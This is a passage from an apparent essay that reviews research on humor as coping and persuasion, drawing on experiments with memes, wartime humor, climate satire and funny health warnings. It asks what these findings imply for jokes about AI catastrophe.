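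The headline's claim that memes help people cope is based on an indirect link. Memes raised positive emotion, and people with more positive emotion were more confident in their ability to cope, so the researchers inferred that memes raised confidence by improving mood. The evidence that memes raised positive emotion is solid, because the researchers randomly chose who saw them. But the link between positive emotion and confidence is only a correlation, and people who already felt able to cope may have been in a better mood for that reason, whatever they had just looked at. Since the memes made no overall difference to confidence, the indirect link is weak evidence that they helped.

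The comparison between captions bears more directly on AI. People who saw COVID-19 captions reported less stress about the pandemic, and more thought about what they were looking at, than people who saw the same images with unrelated captions. This is some evidence that a joke about the threat itself helps more than a cheerful distraction, and that people don't have to stop thinking about a threat to feel better. The comparison doesn't establish that the COVID-19 memes reduced stress more than the plain text did. The text group also thought harder about what they read than the meme groups did.

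Cuteness seemed to work against coping. People found memes with animals cuter than memes with humans, but they thought about the animal memes less and felt less able to cope after seeing them. An AI joke with a sad robot puppy might cheer people up without making them more confident about the future.

Seeing three images in one sitting is very little exposure. People who joke about AI every day with friends who share their fear may get more from it, including the companionship that Obrdlik thought mattered most. They could also get so used to the jokes that they no longer feel any effect.

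### People under fire and people watching

People in a war face real danger and joke with one another, so their humor is closer to the gallows humor that Freud and Obrdlik described. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to a war, and most of the research is about the jokes, with little on how they affected people.

*TikTok war humor* (2025) covers 257 humorous videos that Israelis posted in the two months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and includes interviews with seven people who made such videos. In one video, a woman films her mother clearing out a supermarket after an official announcement. In another, a man imitates a well-known television reporter who kept broadcasting from under a table during a missile attack. Soldiers appeared in at least 40% of the videos, laughing at their own heavy gear or joining a fashion for mustaches. Jokes about the danger of death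 were quite rare.

The creators said that humor helped them. One described it as a way of zooming out. Another spent nearly 24 hours a day on his phone in the first days because he couldn't sleep and was desperate for something funny. A third joked that her old fears had vanished, and that when she saw a cockroach she invited it to sit down and watch TV with her. These descriptions of relief are believable, but all seven people had chosen to make funny videos, so they were likely to think that funny videos help. The researchers didn't measure how viewers felt and recommended that future research do so.

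Romansky (2023), in *#We’reLaughingSoWe'reNotGivingUp*, examined 61 humorous Ukrainian posts from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion, each with at least half a million views, and classed 50 of them as a form of coping. The largest group, 23 posts, dealt with subjects unrelated to the war, such as untidy stacks of food containers or awkward phone calls, and Romansky counted them as distraction. Only six confronted fears directly. Romansky also classed a collection of bloopers from the national news broadcast as coping, reasoning that laughter releases the embarrassment of making mistakes in a serious setting. That reading is reasonable, but some of the post's 6.3 million views may have come from people who simply enjoyed watching newsreaders swear.

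A survey from the first weeks of the war in Ukraine suggests that joking was a minor way of coping. Xu, Pavlova and colleagues (2023), in *Mental health symptoms and coping strategies among Ukrainians during the Russia-Ukraine war*, questioned 801 adults there in late March 2022. More than half had symptoms of anxiety. On whether they had been joking about the situation or making fun of it, respondents averaged 3.07 on a seven-point scale, on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. Of the ten ways of coping in the survey, only giving up scored lower, at 2.94. Getting emotional support from others scored highest, at 5.06. How much people joked was not clearly related to how many symptoms they had.

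It may have been too early for jokes. None of the posts in Romansky's sample date from the first three months, though her cutoff of half a million views would exclude jokes that stayed among friends. The review *Psychological and environmental factors influencing resilience among Ukrainian refugees* lists a study of the war's first 15 days in which humor appeared only from day 11. Venting and blaming came in the first five days, and active attempts to deal with the situation began on day six. Some of the Israeli creators also held back. For about six weeks, one posted only arguments for Israel's side aimed at foreign audiences, and another spent the first days frantically sharing photographs of missing people. They, at least, acted before they joked, so joking was not a substitute for action.

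Onlookers can joke sooner than people in danger, and about worse things. In January 2020, after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, many young Americans posted memes about having to fight in World War III. Most of them were thousands of miles from any fighting, and the United States had ended the draft in 1973. They joked about the catastrophe itself, whereas the Israelis mostly joked about supermarkets, bomb shelters and army life. The contrast is only an impression, because nobody has counted the two sets of jokes in the same way, but it fits the idea that distance makes a terrible thing easier to laugh at.

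Tact is another explanation. One Israeli creator stopped joking about captivity while children were held hostage in Gaza, and another spent an hour deciding whether a sketch could include the word "funeral". One creator said he liked every kind of humor in private but avoided black humor online because it might reach someone it would hurt. People under fire therefore probably enjoy more gallows humor among themselves than their public posts show. Nobody has yet lost family to an AI catastrophe, so one of the main reasons for restraint doesn't apply to jokes about it.

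Jokes about AI doom look more like the World War III memes, because they usually go straight to the extinction of humanity. The people making them may still be distressed. *Depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress during the 2022 Russo-Ukrainian war* compares 385 people in Ukraine with 188 in Taiwan, who were watching from far away but had reason to fear an attack by China. The Taiwanese averaged 40.4 on a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress symptoms, barely below the Ukrainians' 41.4, and scored much higher on avoidance (1.60 compared with 0.91). Participants recruited one another, so neither group represents its country. Still, someone can be badly frightened by a disaster that has so far happened only to other people, and Black's fear of AI may be similar.

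### Asking people whether memes help

Climate change resembles AI doom more closely than a war does, because for many people the worst of it lies in the future. For the master's thesis *Climate Change Memes to Prevent Anxious Dreams*, Peters (2021) surveyed 93 people about climate memes and anxiety. Three-quarters rated their climate anxiety at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale. Thirty-four thought climate memes could lower anxiety, 12 thought they could raise it, and 31 thought they could do either. The rest saw no effect or had no opinion. One person compared climate anxiety to built-up pressure and the memes to a release valve.

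These answers show what some people who like memes believe about them, but can't show that memes lower anxiety. Peters recruited 77 of the respondents through a personal Facebook page, where many contacts had studied or worked in sustainability. The other 16 came from a Reddit forum for climate memes. People who found such memes distressing would probably have left that forum and never seen the survey. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

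Peters asked people for their opinion about an effect, so even a perfectly representative sample would not have shown whether the effect exists. Detecting it would require comparing the anxiety of people who saw memes with that of similar people who didn't. Myrick's participants, for example, felt more cheerful after seeing memes. If asked, many might have said that the memes had helped with their stress, but the comparison with the text group shows no such benefit.

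People's descriptions of their own habits are somewhat more useful. When Peters asked people how they coped with climate anxiety, only 11 mentioned humor or memes, while more than a third mentioned activism or reducing their own environmental footprint. Peters suspects that people underreport humor because they remember going to a protest better than laughing at something on their phone.

### Does feeling better make people do less?

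Relief may free people who were paralyzed by fear, or it may remove the worry that would have moved them to act. People gave the COVID-19 captions extra thought, which suggests that jokes can help people keep facing a threat. The Reddit forum's history also suggests this. Its creator told Peters that they had started it to promote climate activism after being disappointed by low turnout at weekly protests. One member found it less stressful than other places to discuss the climate.

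In the Ukrainian survey, on the other hand, people who said they were taking action to improve their situation were more likely to have symptoms of anxiety, and people who were making plans were more likely to have insomnia. If worry drove them to act and plan, calming them down might have led them to do less of both. But people were surveyed only once, and taking action in a war could easily make a person more anxious.

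As another reason for concern, Samson and Gross mention a long-term study in which children who were more cheerful at 12 had higher death rates later, perhaps because they worried less about risks to their health. Cheerfulness isn't the same as dark humor, and that explanation is a guess, but it describes one way feeling fine could be bad for someone.

Relief could have both effects, on different people. Peters cites the psychologist Dan Rubin, who describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of climate anxiety, in which a person worries enough to stay engaged but not so much that it disrupts everyday life. Rubin thinks the right amount varies from person to person. A calming joke could therefore lead many people to act more and many others to act less, with an average effect close to zero. To detect this, researchers would need to know how frightened people were before they heard the joke.

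Joking could also reduce action without making anyone less worried. Peters discusses "slacktivism", in which people feel good about supporting a cause online without contributing anything tangible. Someone who shares the *AI Laser* meme might feel they have done their part, and so never write to a politician, but stay as worried as before.

According to *Humor Coping Reduces the Positive Relationship between Avoidance Coping Strategies*, people who use humor to cope tend to use more of the strategies that involve facing a problem and also more of those that involve avoiding it, so joking alone doesn't show which a person is doing. *Sanity through Insanity* describes the findings on whether dark humor in particular reduces distress as mixed, so jokes about AI catastrophe may not bring the relief that both sides of the argument assume.

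Only two of these studies recorded any action, both through self-report, and neither tested whether humor changed it. Xu and colleagues asked people about both joking and taking action, but used the answers to predict symptoms, not to find out whether people who joked took less action. Peters's respondents volunteered information about their activism, but nothing showed whether memes had encouraged or replaced it. None of the experiments with pictures or COVID-19 memes measured action.

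In the experiments by Samson and Gross, joking lowered negative emotion by roughly a third to two-thirds of a point more than looking again did, on a scale from 0 to 6. In Myrick's experiment, memes didn't lower anxiety at all. The relief from one joke is therefore probably too small to make Ruth much more or less willing to act. Years of joking about AI with the same friends might change her willingness, but an hour-long experiment can't detect that. A better test would take people who are already worried about AI, have some joke about it and others discuss it seriously for several weeks, and then count how many in each group accept an invitation to do something, such as attend a public meeting. Researchers who study climate humor have done part of this by asking people about their civic intentions after they watch or read it.

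## Experiments with climate change satire and memes

Researchers have tested humor about climate change in more controlled experiments than humor about any similar danger. They typically show some people a funny video and others a serious or unrelated one. Then they ask everyone how certain they are that the climate is changing, how dangerous they think it is, and what they intend to do about it. The funny messages have usually had small effects or none, and different experiments have found effects on different outcomes.

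### A joke that worked once

Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening video about climate change, a satirical weather report about it, a purely informational video, or a control video. People who saw either the frightening or the satirical video were more likely than the control group to say they would take part in climate activism, for instance by contacting elected officials or volunteering for an advocacy group. Only the frightening video directly raised perceived risk.

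This result did not hold up when the experiment was repeated. It had suggested that humor can move an audience without scaring it, and it had counted against the idea that laughing uses up the motive to act. The same four researchers and one new colleague preregistered a repeat of the experiment and ran it with the same videos, the same questions and a similar sample. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) reported that the main effects did not reappear for either the funny video or the frightening one.

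The funny video did again raise perceived risk among people aged 18 to 21, but not among older participants. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed, which is generous to the original study.

The team considered several explanations, including the difficulty of studying messages about a fast-changing issue. The first result may also have been partly due to chance. If rapid change is the explanation, experiments on jokes about AI will probably go out of date even sooner.

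### Taking the anger out

Satire often mixes humor with indignation, and the two might work against each other. To separate them, Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi, in *Kimmel on Climate* (2019), edited a segment from the late-night show *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* in which the host talks about climate change and the Republican politician Sarah Palin. They made four versions: one with only the information, one with the humor, one with the indignation, and one with both. Young American adults watched one of these or were in a control group.

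Chris Skurka had expected the version with both to be funny without making the subject seem less serious. *Jokes Are a Surprisingly Effective Way To Talk About Climate Change* (Yeo, 2020) reports that it was the least effective of the four. Skurka suspected that a host who adds contempt to his jokes comes across as abrasive.

Press coverage has made the experiment sound more favorable to jokes than it was. Yeo's title is one example. Another is National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire*, which said the experiment showed that a Kimmel segment led people to perceive greater risks from climate change. The researchers wrote only that a late-night host can affect young adults' perceived risk and intentions "under certain conditions".

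Responses also varied by political party. Republicans and Democrats differed less in perceived risk when the segment had no humor, and Republicans were less amused than Democrats by the mockery of Palin. The researchers concluded that a comedian can raise Republicans' perceived risk by leaving out jokes about climate deniers and big corporations. A meme like *AI Laser* could similarly be less effective at raising perceived risk among people who admire AI companies.

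Harsh humor might also reduce trust in the speaker. *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (2025) reports an experiment with 723 people that compared gentle satire, harsh satire and a control condition. It measured how trustworthy people found a scientist in an audio clip about renewable energy. Trust in the speaker also matters in discussions of AI, because few listeners can check the technical arguments themselves and most have to decide whom to believe.

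Yeo also describes a stand-up comedy course at the University of Colorado Boulder, where the students told the jokes themselves. Most were majoring in environmental studies and had found the subject depressing. The course used good-natured humor, such as wordplay and exaggeration, and avoided shaming anyone. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the students said they felt more hopeful about climate change when they engaged with it in a fun way, and 83% felt this made their commitment to action more sustainable.

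Of the people studied in climate research, these students most resemble Ruth, who already takes the danger seriously and tells her joke to someone else. However, the survey had no comparison group, the students described their own commitment shortly after performing, and nobody recorded what they did over the following year.

### Talking sinkholes and climate memes

In the 2022 experiment with nature documentaries, Skurka and colleagues avoided political targets. They recruited 1,507 American adults, split about equally among Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Some watched panoramic footage of waterfalls, mountains and forests set to uplifting music, meant to inspire awe. Others watched the same kind of footage with comic narration by an improvisation performer. In one version, the performer voiced the scenery, including a sinkhole that boasted about how dangerous it was. The parodies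 ended with the text "Earth is hilarious. Let's keep it that way", followed by a request to take action against climate change or air pollution. A control group watched travel tips or factory footage.

The table gives standardized differences from the control group, where 0 means no difference.

| Outcome | Parody | Awe |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | +.06 | +.12 |
| Perceived risk | +.07 | +.11 |
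| Support for climate policies | +.03 (not significant) | +.11 |
| Activism intentions | +.05 (not significant) | +.16 |
| Intentions to change personal habits | +.02 (not significant) | +.11 |

The parodies' effects on belief and perceived risk were roughly a quarter of a point each on seven-point scales. Even these effects may not be due to the jokes, because the parodies also contained beautiful scenery and a request for action, which the control videos lacked. People in the awe group saw the same scenery and a nearly identical request without any jokes. They reported clearly higher policy support and intentions than the parody group, and about the same perceived risk.

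The parodies weren't very funny, though. People rated their amusement at 4.10 out of 7, compared with 3.69 for the travel tips and factory footage. The researchers also noted that the jokes had little to do with climate change, and that humor tends to persuade better when it is about the topic. A funnier and more relevant parody might have had a larger effect.

The parodies clearly raised belief in climate change among Republicans (.13) but not among Democrats (.08) or Independents (−.04). They also clearly raised perceived risk among Democrats (.13), but that increase was borderline among Republicans (.09) and absent among Independents. The Republican result suggests that humor can reach a skeptical audience if it doesn't mock them. The results don't support the idea that Independents are the easiest to persuade.

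The team also offered everyone a link to learn more about protecting the environment. Only 23 people clicked it, too few to analyze, even though clicking takes little effort and most participants had just watched a video asking them to act. Participants had rated their likelihood of activism at 3.83 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint, so stated intentions are evidently a poor guide to what people will do a minute later.

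*Changing the World One Meme at a Time* (Zhang and Pinto, 2021) found that people who saw climate memes had stronger intentions to engage with climate issues online, and that empathy helped explain the effect. The memes did not change perceived risk. Posting about climate change takes very little effort, so this may be the "slacktivism" that Peters discussed.

The parodies raised perceived risk but did not clearly raise intentions. The memes raised intentions but not perceived risk, as did the satirical weather report in its first test. The experiments differed in audience, format and questions, so it is hard to know whether these patterns reflect real differences between kinds of humor.

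### What did the comedian mean?

People can also misread a joke, especially if the teller stays in character throughout. Brewer and McKnight (2015) tested this in *Climate as Comedy* with 424 students and one-minute clips from two satirical news programs. Both clips were about Richard Muller, a physicist skeptical of climate research, whose own study had confirmed that the Earth was warming. The oil billionaires Charles and David Koch had partly funded the study. On *The Daily Show*, Jon Stewart told the story with obvious sarcasm. On *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert told it deadpan, in his usual character of a conservative talk show host, and acted shocked by the evidence. A control group watched a clip from *Finding Bigfoot*.

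On a nine-point scale of certainty that global warming is happening, the control group averaged 6.32, Stewart's viewers 6.91 and Colbert's 6.83. These effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers noted that they had no group watching ordinary news about Muller, so a serious report might have raised certainty just as much.

Brewer and McKnight then asked the students what the host himself believed. Among Stewart's viewers, 67% said he believed in global warming. Among Colbert's viewers, 52% said he did, 32% found his view unclear, and 16% thought he believed warming was not happening. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to think Colbert believed in global warming (65% compared with 41%), but the two groups did not clearly differ about Stewart.

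This is the best available evidence on ironic detachment, although Colbert was using irony to make a point. When cues to a speaker's view are missing, some listeners seem to infer it from their own politics. Colbert was famous, and his character had been on television for years. Someone who sees a stranger's deadpan joke about AI online has much less information about what the speaker believes. Readers of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post also had trouble working out his view, even though many of them knew his work well.

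Despite the confusion, Colbert's clip worked about as well as Stewart's, and neither clip clearly affected liberals more than conservatives. One likely reason is that both clips contained a surprising fact. A viewer could completely misjudge Colbert and still learn that an oil-funded skeptic had changed his mind.

Irony can also make people think harder. Becker and Anderson (2019), in *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, showed each of 141 undergraduates one of three two-minute videos. In one, from the satirical outlet The Onion, a fake climate scientist complains about how much work it takes to fake global warming, including getting every scientist in the world to lie. In the other humorous video, from The Weather Channel, a reporter explains that the changing climate has ruined small talk. One surfer complains about the cold weather, another angrily confronts him about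 melting the glaciers, and the jokes are at the expense of people on both sides. The control video was a news report about a Ferris wheel accident.

Students who watched The Onion reported thinking more about the message, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale compared with 2.75 for The Weather Channel. They also argued back more, averaging 3.01 compared with 2.60. Becker and Anderson concluded that viewers "quickly discounted" the Weather Channel video, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference in message discounting, 3.38 for The Weather Channel and 3.04 for The Onion, was not statistically significant.

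The result for arguing back is also hard to interpret. The questionnaire asked students whether they disagreed with the speaker, but The Onion's speaker was only pretending to believe that global warming is a hoax. Students who got the joke and accepted the science would have disagreed with what he said, so higher scores might mean that the satire worked.

Becker and Anderson compared one-sided with two-sided satire, but The Onion's video was also harsher and more ironic than the other video and came from a different outlet. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell which of these differences mattered. They measured how students processed the videos and left open whether the students' views about the climate changed.

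Other experiments measured changes in people's views on climate change and found the largest changes among those who cared least to begin with. National Geographic describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers in which an Onion video made apathetic viewers more certain that climate change is happening and is a serious problem. In another experiment, people watched John Oliver stage a debate in which the science presenter Bill Nye and 96 other scientists drown out three doubters. Viewers became more certain that scientists believe in human-caused warming, which made them more certain that warming is happening. The effect was strongest among people least interested in science.

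These two results support the hope that jokes can convey a warning to people who would otherwise ignore it. But apathetic viewers watched the clips because researchers asked them to, and outside an experiment they might have scrolled past.

### The same message without the joke

In most of these experiments, the funny and serious messages also differed in other ways, such as the speaker or the information. Droog and Burgers (2024) kept the rest of the message nearly constant in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*. Across six experiments, 3,139 Americans read short invented transcripts about climate change, student debt or Brexit.

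Each transcript began with the same serious information about the issue, and only the ending varied. In one version, the host made a joking comparison. The student debt transcript, for example, likened debt to herpes, because almost everybody has it and you eventually have to tell your partner. In another version, the host made a joking exaggeration, and in a third he made a similar point seriously. In the two climate experiments, all three versions named Trevor Noah, then the host of *The Daily Show*, as the speaker, so even the serious version was presented as coming from a comedy program. The experiments on debt and Brexit added a version from a real news anchor.

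The discounting scores below come from the first climate experiment (486 people), and the other scores come from the second (489 people). The last column shows agreement that climate change is a problem for the planet.

| Ending of the climate transcript | Discounting (1–7) | Worry (1–7) | Anger (1–7) | Agreement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking comparison | 3.06 | 3.30 | 2.31 | 78.5 |
| Joking exaggeration | 3.22 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 80.3 |
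| Serious | 2.19 | 4.13 | 3.18 | 79.4 |

People who read the joking comparison were 0.83 points less worried than those who read the serious ending, or about half a standard deviation. Worry among those who read the joking exaggeration fell in between and was not clearly different from either group's. Yet all three groups agreed about equally that climate change is a problem. People can evidently feel less worried about a danger without becoming less convinced that it exists.

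The jokes also raised discounting by about a point. But even after reading a joke, people on average still disagreed that the host was just joking, so they took the satire slightly less seriously without dismissing it.

These experiments also tested the two persuasion theories applied to Tom, message discounting and the mental effort of getting a joke. Across the three experiments that measured both, the jokes clearly increased discounting (a correlation of .44), but people found them no harder to follow than the serious versions. However, the comparisons came with an explanation of why the two things were alike, so readers had little to work out. The paperclip joke has no such explanation and might take more effort.

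Droog and Burgers think the jokes had opposing effects that canceled out. People who found a message funnier tended to agree with it more, while those who discounted it more or worried less tended to agree with it less. This is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the jokes, not people's reactions to them, and a person who already agrees with a joke will probably find it funnier. The participants were also fairly liberal and already agreed strongly that climate change is a problem, which left little room for any version to persuade them.

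### Small effects on average

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humor and persuasion on many subjects. The correlation between humor and persuasion was .13, so humor accounted for under 2% of the differences in how persuaded people were. The effect was largest for knowledge (.23) and smaller for attitudes (.12) and intentions (.09), and the analysis found no effect on behavior. Parody was the most persuasive type of humor.

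Some researchers had hoped for a "sleeper effect", in which a joke persuades people later, when they remember its point but have forgotten it was a joke. Such an effect would matter a lot for AI, since many people heard about robot overlords years before they heard a serious argument. Walter and colleagues found no support for the effect. They found that moderately intense humor persuaded people more than very mild or very intense humor, and that humor related to the message worked better on people who were already highly involved in the subject.

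Studies of satirical news alone have had similar results. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) pooled results from 22,969 people. Droog and Burgers cite it among research that has found no strong and consistent evidence that satire directly changes attitudes.

A small average effect can still matter if a joke reaches enough people, because a slight change in millions of viewers could help a campaign more than a large change in a few hundred. But the average can also be small because people moved in opposite directions, as may have happened with the best-known climate satire of recent years.

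### *Don't Look Up*

In Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (December 2021), two scientists discover a comet that will destroy the Earth in six months and try to warn everyone. The World's *‘Don’t Look Up’ exposes the absurdity — and consequences — of climate change denial* (2022) describes the comet as a metaphor and climate change denial as the film's target. The film, which stars Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence, reached a larger audience than any experiment could, with a record 150 million streaming hours in a single week.

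That figure comes from Marshall and Lu's *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, a newsletter from the climate messaging group Potential Energy. They also reported a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. Democrats who watched the film became 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate change, Independents became 9% more supportive, and Republicans became 15% less supportive.

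If those figures are right, the film helped with Independents and backfired with Republicans, much as disposition theory would predict for a satire of climate denial. The nature parodies, by contrast, didn't affect Independents. But the film study was a survey, so some of the differences may reflect who chose to watch, unless viewers and non-viewers had similar opinions beforehand.

Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022 to compare viewers with non-viewers on climate concern, motivation to act and support for policies. They also compared the attitudes of viewers who felt deeply immersed in the film with those of other viewers. Like the first comparison, this one can't separate the film's effect from people's existing attitudes, because someone already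 worried about the climate would probably find the film more absorbing.

The comet resembles AI doom more closely than it resembles climate change, since it would kill everyone at once. But the film's audience knows that the comet is real and that the scientists are right, so anybody who ignores them looks foolish. If a satirist wrote the same film about AI, people who doubt the danger would object that the script assumed it was real.

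### How far this applies to an overlords joke

Nearly all of this evidence concerns professional comedy. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026) reviewed 34 experiments on humor outside advertising. Fifteen used existing material from traditional media, such as television clips, and only four used social media posts by ordinary users. Most of the jokes people make about AI at work or online are of the kind researchers have tested least.

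Professional climate satirists usually want their audience to accept that the climate is changing, and they often include facts or a request. Colbert's viewers learned about Muller's study, and viewers of the nature parodies read a call to action. Someone who says "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords" gives the listener no new fact and asks for nothing. If the facts or requests persuaded people in the climate experiments, there is little reason to expect the overlords joke to persuade anyone.

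The paperclip joke is a partial exception because it has an argument behind it, though listeners have to find it themselves. *Introducing Deepgeek* is also closer to the satire in these experiments because it is a complete parody with a recognizable target. But it parodies the way people warn about AI, so it might persuade readers to take the warnings less seriously.

Climate change also gives people specific things they can intend to do. Skurka and colleagues could ask about ten personal actions, such as recycling, and about policies such as more government investment in wind and solar power, which most people have heard of. Tom would struggle to name even one thing he could do about AI doom, so a joke might raise his concern without changing his intentions.

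Tom's inexperience could also make him easier to influence. Brewer and McKnight suggested that satire might have stronger effects when people's existing views are weaker. Even their control group was fairly sure that global warming was happening, whereas Tom has barely thought about AI doom. But weak opinions can move in either direction. Climate satirists mostly agree with climate scientists, so most of their jokes support the same view. People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who find that fear ridiculous both joke about it, often in the same words.

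The experiments also tested single clips, whereas people hear the overlords joke for years. After controlling for politics and other viewing habits, Brewer and McKnight found that students who regularly watched Stewart or Colbert were no more certain about global warming than other students. That might mean repeated satire has little lasting effect, although neither program had covered climate change much in the preceding months.

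Droog and Burgers's results are the most likely to carry over to casual jokes, because they compared messages that differed mainly in whether they contained a joke. The joke made people less worried and more inclined to discount the message, but it didn't change their overall opinion. Ruth's paperclip joke could have the same effect on a colleague who has already read about AI risk. But Noah's invented audience got a serious explanation of the problem just before the joke, while Tom gets a box of paperclips with no explanation.

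## Experiments on whether joking makes a danger seem smaller

If joking lets people dismiss a threat, a funny warning should make the danger seem smaller than a serious warning would. Researchers in marketing and health communication have tested this on topics such as drunk driving, unprotected sex and COVID-19. In some of their experiments, the funny warnings did make the danger seem smaller. But when one of the researchers retested a set of funny and serious warnings on the same topics, people took the problems about equally seriously after both kinds. Funny warnings also tend to attract bigger audiences, which might make up for a slightly weaker effect on each viewer.

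### Ten funny warnings and ten serious ones

In *Not a Problem*, McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) paired funny public service advertisements with serious ones on the same subjects. *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) describes the ten pairs. One funny ad compared drunk driving to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, and its serious counterpart showed a mother and child crying as police told them the father was dead. Another funny ad was for a ravaged-looking Barbie doll called "Teen Mommy Darcy". In the serious version, Sarah Palin's daughter Bristol talked about the consequences of teenage pregnancy.

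People judged a problem less important to solve after seeing the funny ad. In a second experiment, McGraw and colleagues worked with a nonprofit that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health, and found that funny ads were less effective than a serious one at getting people to search for health information. Searching takes little effort, but it is actual behavior, which few of the experiments on climate humor or coping measured.

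Julie Schiro, one of the three researchers, then showed the same twenty ads to 491 people online for a doctoral dissertation. This time the funny ads did no overall harm. On seven-point scales, people rated the problem's seriousness at 5.29 after a funny ad and 5.32 after a serious one, and their intentions to act at 3.78 and 3.65. They also liked the funny ads more (5.11 versus 4.45).

Like Droog and Burgers, Schiro thinks humor has opposing effects that cancel out. It makes a problem seem trivial, but it also makes people like the ad, and people who like an ad tend to agree with it. After adjusting for liking, the funny ads did score lower on seriousness, 5.19 compared with 5.43. This is weaker evidence than the unadjusted result, because Schiro randomly assigned the ads but not how much people liked them. It also matters less to anyone running a campaign, since how much a real audience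 likes an ad is part of how they respond to it.

In one of the dissertation's three other experiments, 235 people saw a tombstone engraved with a driver's last text message, either a funny one such as "#YOLO" (you only live once) or an ordinary one such as "Be there soon". Both groups rated the seriousness of texting while driving at 5.66. In another, 81 students saw either funny ads or heartwarming ones that were about equally well liked. Those who saw the funny ads gave lower seriousness ratings (5.03 compared with 5.55), but the result was borderline and the sample was small. When Schiro pooled all the experiments that compared funny ads with other kinds, the overall effect on seriousness and on intentions was close to zero.

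The remaining experiment showed all 178 students the same ad, the "#YOLO" tombstone, but changed how they thought about it. Some listed four reasons why it was serious, and the others listed reasons why it was funny or a mixture of both. Afterwards, 68% of the first group chose to learn about apps that prevent texting while driving, compared with 49% of the others. Something similar might happen with the paperclip story, which people can treat as an argument or as a gag. But about equal shares of both groups signed a pledge not to text and drive. Those who listed reasons why the tombstone was funny also liked the ad less, which may account for their lower interest in the apps. Schiro calls the conclusions tentative.

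### Stand-up comedy and a sitcom

In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne compared stand-up comedy with serious commentary on issues such as gun control and drug legalization. People thought carefully about the comedy but also discounted it as just a joke. Someone who hears a joke about AI and paperclips could therefore work out what it means and still decide not to take it seriously.

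According to Schiro, the comedy and the commentary were about equally persuasive at first. A week later, there was partial evidence that the comedy had become more persuasive than the commentary. Nabi and colleagues suggested that people had kept thinking about the material while the "just a joke" label faded, but they did not test this directly. This would be a sleeper effect, and Walter and colleagues found no support for that effect across many studies, so one partial result is weak evidence.

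*Entertainment-Education in the Context of Humor* (Moyer-Gusé, Mahood and Brookes, 2011) examined how a television comedy's treatment of an unplanned pregnancy affected viewers. Schiro reports that the humor trivialized the consequences of unprotected sex, but she also counts this among the experiments in which humor's good and bad effects seemed to cancel out. A comedy's plot can also make a danger look small, as in "Deep Space Homer", where viewers learn that Kent Brockman was wrong and no giant ants are coming.

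### Insults from a village loudspeaker

In *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Xiao and Yu describe an experiment they ran in China from 30 January to 2 February 2020, when the epidemic was new and frightening. They showed 139 people a video in which a village official used a loudspeaker to tell everyone to stay at home. In the serious version, he relied on facts. In the funny version, he insulted people who tried to go out and gather, as some real Chinese village leaders and Italian mayors did in videos that became popular that year.

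| Average rating (1–7) | Funny video | Serious video |
|---|---|---|
| Likability of the official | 5.55 | 5.10 |
| Perceived risk | 4.84 | 5.46 |
| Intention to like, share or comment on the video | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| Intention to follow the rules and persuade others to | 5.59 | 5.73 |

People liked the joking official more and thought the virus less dangerous, and both differences were statistically significant. They planned to do about the same things, with no statistically significant difference in intentions.

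Before the video, participants saw a news report that the village of 600 residents had either no confirmed cases or 49 new ones. Among those who had heard about the 49 cases, the joke lowered perceived risk from 5.90 to 4.65. It may also have weakened their intention to follow the rules (5.57, compared with 6.18 without the joke), though this result was borderline. Among those who believed the village had no cases, the joke made no clear difference to perceived risk, but it made them like the official more and feel more inclined to share the video.

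Ruth thinks of AI as a disease that is already making people in a village ill, while Tom hasn't heard of a single case. If the pattern carries over, her joke will hardly change how dangerous Tom thinks AI is, because he doesn't yet think it is dangerous. The same joke could do more harm after a serious AI accident, when people have started to worry and need to decide what to do.

Each of the four groups had about 35 people, so these numbers are imprecise, and Xiao and Yu suggest treating the experiment as a pilot. Participants also found the serious video much more rational than the funny one, so the funny one may have lowered perceived risk partly because it contained fewer facts.

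Xiao and Yu also mention "Preparedness 101: Zombie Apocalypse", a campaign that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published on social media in 2011. Later research found that its humor helped the information spread online but weakened people's intention to take protective action. The CDC's audience knew that zombies were imaginary, and many people who hear jokes about robot overlords assume that the robots are imaginary too.

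### Many likes and few actions

*Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of funny health messages produced by professionals. Nineteen of the studies measured audience engagement, mostly by counting views, likes, comments and shares, and 18 of those found that funny messages did better. The exception, a study of YouTube messages about depression and anxiety, found that funny messages got fewer likes. The overall result is consistent, but most of these studies were not randomized, so funny posts may have done well partly because organizations joked about easier subjects or put more work into the jokes.

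The other 13 studies were experiments on persuasion, with more mixed results. In one, humorous posts from the CDC about social distancing aroused less fear and guilt, which was associated with lower estimates of how likely and how serious COVID-19 was. Direct effects on health behavior were rare. Hu and colleagues name only two examples, and both were intentions, one to look for more health information and the other to buy healthy food.

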